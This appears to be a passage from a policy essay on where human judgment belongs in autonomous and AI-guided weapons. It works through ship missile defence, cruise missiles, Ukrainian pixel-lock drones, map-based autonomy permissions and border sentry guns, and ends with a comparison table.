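American warships with the Aegis combat system already follow this pattern. According to the Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026), the commander selects among "doctrines", preset mixes of automation for different threats, rather than approving every interception. The commander can also warn civilian traffic away and leave automatic fire off when no attack is likely. A crew member should be able to veto firing at missiles detected farther out, and should have the wider picture of the airspace that the Patriot crew lacked in 2003.

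A base beside an airport is harder to protect in this way. Testers could run its defences without ammunition for months and record what the system would have fired at. Suppose 100 airliners pass each day. A month without a mistake, or about 3,000 flights, would support a claimed error rate below one in 1,000. At that rate, the system might still fire at an airliner every ten days. To support a claim of one in a million, testers would need about three million flights, or 82 years of traffic. Setting better limits on where the system can fire automatically is more practical. The base could require human approval to fire at anything in the airport's flight paths and allow automatic fire elsewhere.

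### A missile sent at a building

The error behind the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade came long before the attack. Missy Cummings explains in Technology and Society that the US Central Intelligence Agency supplied coordinates about 460 metres from the intended warehouse.

Cummings concludes that the most meaningful control over attacks on fixed targets probably comes at the final approval of the target. A team picks the building, and a senior official authorises the attack with advice from lawyers. The pilot mostly confirms that the conditions for release are met. A pilot can call off the attack on seeing civilians, but has to fly the aircraft and watch for anti-aircraft missiles at the same time. The embassy bombing supports Cummings's conclusion, because a bomb accurate to one metre instead of ten would only have struck the embassy more exactly, and a pilot's approval would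 have added little.

The same applies to a cruise missile. Its guidance can find a mapped building reliably, so the first two questions in the procedure are easy to answer. People have days to contribute information or judgment, and the law requires them to judge whether the attack is proportionate. The human therefore belongs at the review of the target list, with access to a source that wasn't used to compile it. A current register of embassies might have saved the building in Belgrade, and a recent satellite picture might have saved the school in Minab.

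The information behind an approval can also go out of date while the missile is in flight. At about 880 km/h, a Tomahawk needs nearly two hours to cover 1,000 miles. A last check at launch is useful, as is the ability to redirect or abort the missile if new information arrives during the flight. Some weapons send pictures until impact, which gives an operator a brief chance to notice that the missile is heading for the wrong building. Cummings warns that people make poor decisions under such time pressure, so this can only be a last resort.

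Staff can test the target review by inserting false entries, such as a school labelled as a barracks, and counting how many reach final approval. If most get through, the review needs better sources, and giving the pilot or the missile's operator another control wouldn't help.

### A Ukrainian drone that loses its link

The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) describes an attack on abandoned warehouses near the Russian border, where a Russian drone team was thought to be hiding. Jammers had stopped two ordinary drones. A Ukrainian pilot call-signed Lipa then flew in a Bumblebee, a quadcopter from a venture led by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. His navigator compared the camera picture with a digital map and agreed that it was the right building. Lipa flipped a switch, and the drone dived by itself, lost its link on the way down and hit the wall. It was unclear whether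 the strike harmed anyone.

Two people selected this target, and one of them checked it against a second source. The software only had to track the target they had chosen. NORDA Dynamics, a Ukrainian company, sells a module called Underdog that does this for other makers' drones. The pilot places a cursor over the target and approves a "pixel lock", after which the module steers. Intercepted footage described in Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* fits this account, since the screen shows that the drone is awaiting target confirmation before it locks on.

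This was still the usual arrangement in August 2026, according to Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst with a Ukrainian drone regiment. He says in El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo* that the operator identifies and marks the target, and that every system in use keeps significant human involvement, especially in choosing the target. He serves on one side of the war, but the other reports broadly agree with him. A drone used this way has a human in the loop for the attack and isn't an autonomous weapon.

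#### How far out, and how often it hits

Early versions of Underdog could take control 400 metres from the target. NORDA had extended this to 2,000 metres by summer 2025. RBC-Ukraine, citing *Le Monde*, reports a distance of 400 to 500 metres for the TFL-1, a rival module. *LITAVR drone interceptors get terminal guidance system* reports up to two kilometres, depending on the weather, for the LITAVR, a drone that hunts other drones. Its operator confirms the target by eye and presses a button, and can still detonate the interceptor afterwards.

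At the longer distance, more time passes between the human's choice and the drone's arrival. At 25 metres a second, a drone covers 400 metres in 16 seconds and 2,000 metres in 80. If a civilian vehicle comes near the target once every 20 minutes on average, the chance of one arriving after the lock is about 1.3% at the shorter distance and 6.4% at the longer one. Nobody can abort the attack when a vehicle arrives if jamming has cut the link.

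None of the hit rates below comes from an independent trial. They appear in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the American think tank CSIS, and in GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia*, DroneXL (2026) and RBC-Ukraine's report.

| Claimed hit rate | What it covers | Who claims it |
|---|---|---|
| 10–20%, rising to 70–80% | Strikes without and with autonomous navigation | CSIS, drawing on interviews with Ukrainian officials and with manufacturers |
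| 30–50% | Manually flown drones in 2024 | An unnamed Ukrainian official |
| Over 70% | Direct hits by the Bumblebee | A sales pamphlet |
| 10 out of 10 | First test launches of the TFL-1 | Reported test data |

The size of the improvement depends on the starting point. A rise from 15% to 75% is fivefold, but a rise from 40% to 75% is less than double. The meaning of "hit" also varies, since CSIS notes that Ukrainian forces expect these drones to strike within a "reasonable radius" of the target, not at an exact point. Ten hits in ten launches does not prove a near-perfect hit rate, because a drone that hits 74% of the time would manage that about one time in 20.

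Still, machine guidance plausibly helps against jamming by finishing attacks in which the pilot would have lost the drone. But technicians told The New York Times that AI-guided weapons tend to be less accurate than weapons under skilled human control. All these figures measure whether the drone reached the target someone marked, not how often that person marked the wrong person or building.

#### What the drone may do without its operator

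For a pixel-lock drone, a human should approve the target as late as the jamming allows, and there should be a limit on how long the drone may then fly alone. A two-kilometre lock may be reasonable over empty fields but reckless on a village street. The software also needs a rule for losing sight of the target. If a truck disappears behind trees, the drone should break off or crash somewhere harmless rather than look for another truck, because it would then be selecting its own targets.

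NORDA's demonstration for the newspaper didn't test whether the drone's lock could jump to the wrong vehicle. The drone chased a single car in daylight, with no traffic or parked vehicles nearby. Before anyone allowed longer locks near roads, testers would need to drive similar vehicles across the target's path and count how often the lock jumped to one of them.

The newspaper reports that certain weapons can already identify targets without a human at the end of a flight, and that one company has trained software to find and hit a stationary object, such as an oil tank. The Ukrainian defence ministry, quoted in Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system* (2026), describes long-range drones that switch to autonomous control for the final approach and identify military equipment from live video. An expert in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*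 expects operators to stay, but describes an operator guiding a drone to an area where it searches alone. He warns that a drone flying 200 kilometres by itself could go wrong and endanger civilians or friendly troops.

It is uncertain whether anyone has fielded a fully autonomous weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* states that nobody has fielded a drone with end-to-end autonomy and that Russia's V2U comes closest, but later states that Russia "is already fielding fully autonomous systems". These claims are hard to reconcile, and neither establishes what the V2U does in combat.

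### Choosing the software and marking the map

If links fail and drones multiply, humans may be unable to approve each strike. In the August 2026 Lieber Institute article, Michael Carey, who heads the American Society for AI, proposed that commanders instead make two kinds of decision before launch.

They would first choose the drone's program, which sets the types of target it may attack, its rules for attacking them and how much it may do alone. They would then divide a map of the battlefield into cells, each with a risk level, a limit on autonomy and an expiry time. Each drone would have a certified rating. In a cell with no civilians or friendly troops, a suitably rated drone could attack a defined class of target by itself. In a cell with a hospital, the limit would be lower, and a drone without a high enough rating would need direct human control.

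The drone would carry the map and a clock, so it could change its behaviour at a boundary without a radio message. When a cell's permission expired, the drone would switch to its most restrictive mode until someone loaded a new permission. This is a good feature because the permission to attack would end unless an officer renewed it. Armies already use "kill boxes" and no-fire areas in a similar way.

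The proposal deals well with jamming and with the problem of an operator who has only seconds to approve a target. It also answers part of the objection about responsibility. Each cell would have a time stamp and the name of the officer who classified it, so investigators could ask whether the officer classified it correctly and whether the drone had earned its rating. The officer would have had time to think, unlike an operator left to take the blame for a machine's choice.

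Carey counts a cell as low-risk if it contains no civilians or friendly troops, but an enemy soldier in such a cell can still surrender. Asaro and Heyns demand that someone consider whether a particular soldier should die, but under Carey's proposal no one would. His rule for hospitals would even allow fully autonomous attacks near them if the drone's rating were high enough, though he concedes that certified ratings guarantee nothing.

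The map also goes out of date. Suppose civilians enter an empty one-kilometre cell once every 20 hours on average. After an hour, about five of every 100 active cells would no longer be empty. Jamming adds a further error, since a drone without satellite navigation gradually loses track of its position. If its estimate drifts by 1% of the distance flown, the estimate could be 200 metres off after 20 kilometres, enough to put the drone on the wrong side of a boundary. Carey would bar a drone from acting alone in any cell that required better navigation than the drone had.

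The workload may just move from targets to map cells. A strip of front 50 kilometres long and 20 deep contains 1,000 one-kilometre cells. If each needs five minutes of thought every hour, the army needs 83 officers doing nothing else. Cells five kilometres across would need only four officers, but each cell would cover 25 square kilometres and probably contain a farm or two. Carey would welcome maps drafted by AI, with people keeping the final decision. But an officer approving hundreds of these cells would be as tempted to agree with the machine as one approving hundreds of machine-drafted targets.

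He also overstates the case for replacing human approval when he says the war in Ukraine has left the human in the loop "effectively dead". Operators there still choose most targets, and he admits that fibre-optic drones have links nobody can jam. His maps would be most useful as a second layer. A person would approve attacks while the drone's link works, and the maps would limit what the drone can do if the link fails.

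### A gun that fires at people

For a sentry gun on a border, the answers are almost the opposite of those for the ship's defences. Its camera can't show whether a person is a soldier on a raid, a lost farmer or a defector. North Korean soldiers have crossed the border to defect, so even a soldier coming through the fence may not be an enemy. No published trial has proven that software can tell these people apart.

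A human usually has time to contribute to the decision. Someone walking at 1.5 metres a second takes more than five minutes to cover 500 metres, and a runner takes about 100 seconds. Because the gun doesn't move, a cable can connect it to the soldier, who can speak to the person through a loudspeaker and watch the response. If ten people ran at once, one soldier would have only ten seconds for each. The army could then add operators, which is far easier for a gun in a known place than for a swarm of drones.

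The other controls are also strong here. The mount limits where the gun can fire, and fences and signs keep most civilians away. These measures reduce the number of innocent people in front of the gun, but the fence doesn't protect a person who has climbed it by mistake.

There is disagreement over whether a rule reserves this decision for a human. The ICRC's proposed ban would cover a gun that selects people by itself, while American policy would allow one after senior review. For now, the answers to the technical questions are enough reason to require a soldier to approve each shot.

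A similar gun needs less supervision when its targets are drones. The New Voice of Ukraine's *How Ukrainian AI-guided robotic turrets down Russian jet drones with shrapnel clouds* (2026) describes more than a dozen AI-guided turrets near Kyiv, which fire at incoming drones. The drones are fast and carry no people, so the questions to settle are where the shrapnel will fall and what else is in the sky.

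### When only an order holds the weapon back

Some weapons, such as the Altius drones, could already do more by themselves than their users allow. According to Just Security, Israel's Harpy could find and attack enemy radars by itself as far back as the early 1990s, which arguably made it an autonomous weapon by the American definition. Just Security adds that restraint often reflects remaining technical weaknesses, such as unexpected behaviour or vulnerability to hacking. This makes policy limits hard to separate from technical ones.

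How well a policy holds depends on what enforces it. A commander can change an order in a minute, and will be most tempted to when jamming makes approval impossible. A software lock is stronger if changing it requires a code from someone outside the unit. Building the weapon without the ability to select targets is stronger still, though even that may not last. The New York Times points out that talented programmers could copy and modify many of Ukraine's cheap systems.

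Outsiders also have trouble checking how an army uses such a weapon. According to a 2021 report to the UN Security Council, the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone, was used in Libya against retreating forces without a data link to its operator. Some analysts concluded that it had acted autonomously. The manufacturer disputes this and says that a human operator carries out its precision strikes. Knowing the drone's capabilities isn't enough to settle the dispute, because the answer depends on which mode someone used that day.

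An approval step can also become a formality without any change of policy. Boulanin and colleagues warn that a system that appears to be remote-controlled may actually be an autonomous weapon if people merely rubber-stamp its choices. An army that relies on policy should therefore record the mode in use, how long each operator took and how often they refused. If operators refused none of 5,000 proposals, they were probably not really deciding, though the software might be excellent.

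### The four cases side by side

| | Ship or base defence against missiles | Cruise missile at a fixed building | Ukrainian drone after jamming | Sentry gun aimed at people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Can the sensor resolve the distinction?** | Yes, from speed, height and course | Yes, for finding the mapped site | Often, at short range and in clear weather | It can show a person but not their status |
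| **Is recognition proven?** | Better at sea than near an airport | Yes for the location, but not for who is inside | Only by makers' and users' claims | No |
| **Can a human add something in time?** | Before the attack, seldom during it | Yes, over days | Before the link fails | Yes, usually for a minute or more |
| **Does a rule reserve the decision?** | None widely accepted | People must judge proportionality | People must judge proportionality | Disputed; the ICRC's proposed ban would |
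| **Where should the human act?** | Choice of mode and zone, with a veto for distant targets | Target list, a check at launch, and abort if possible | Approval just before the lock, with a limit on distance and time | Approval of each shot |
| **What would justify a change?** | False alarms recorded in local air traffic | Planted errors that get past the review | Trials showing how often the lock jumps to another object | Trials could remove the technical reason, but not a moral one |
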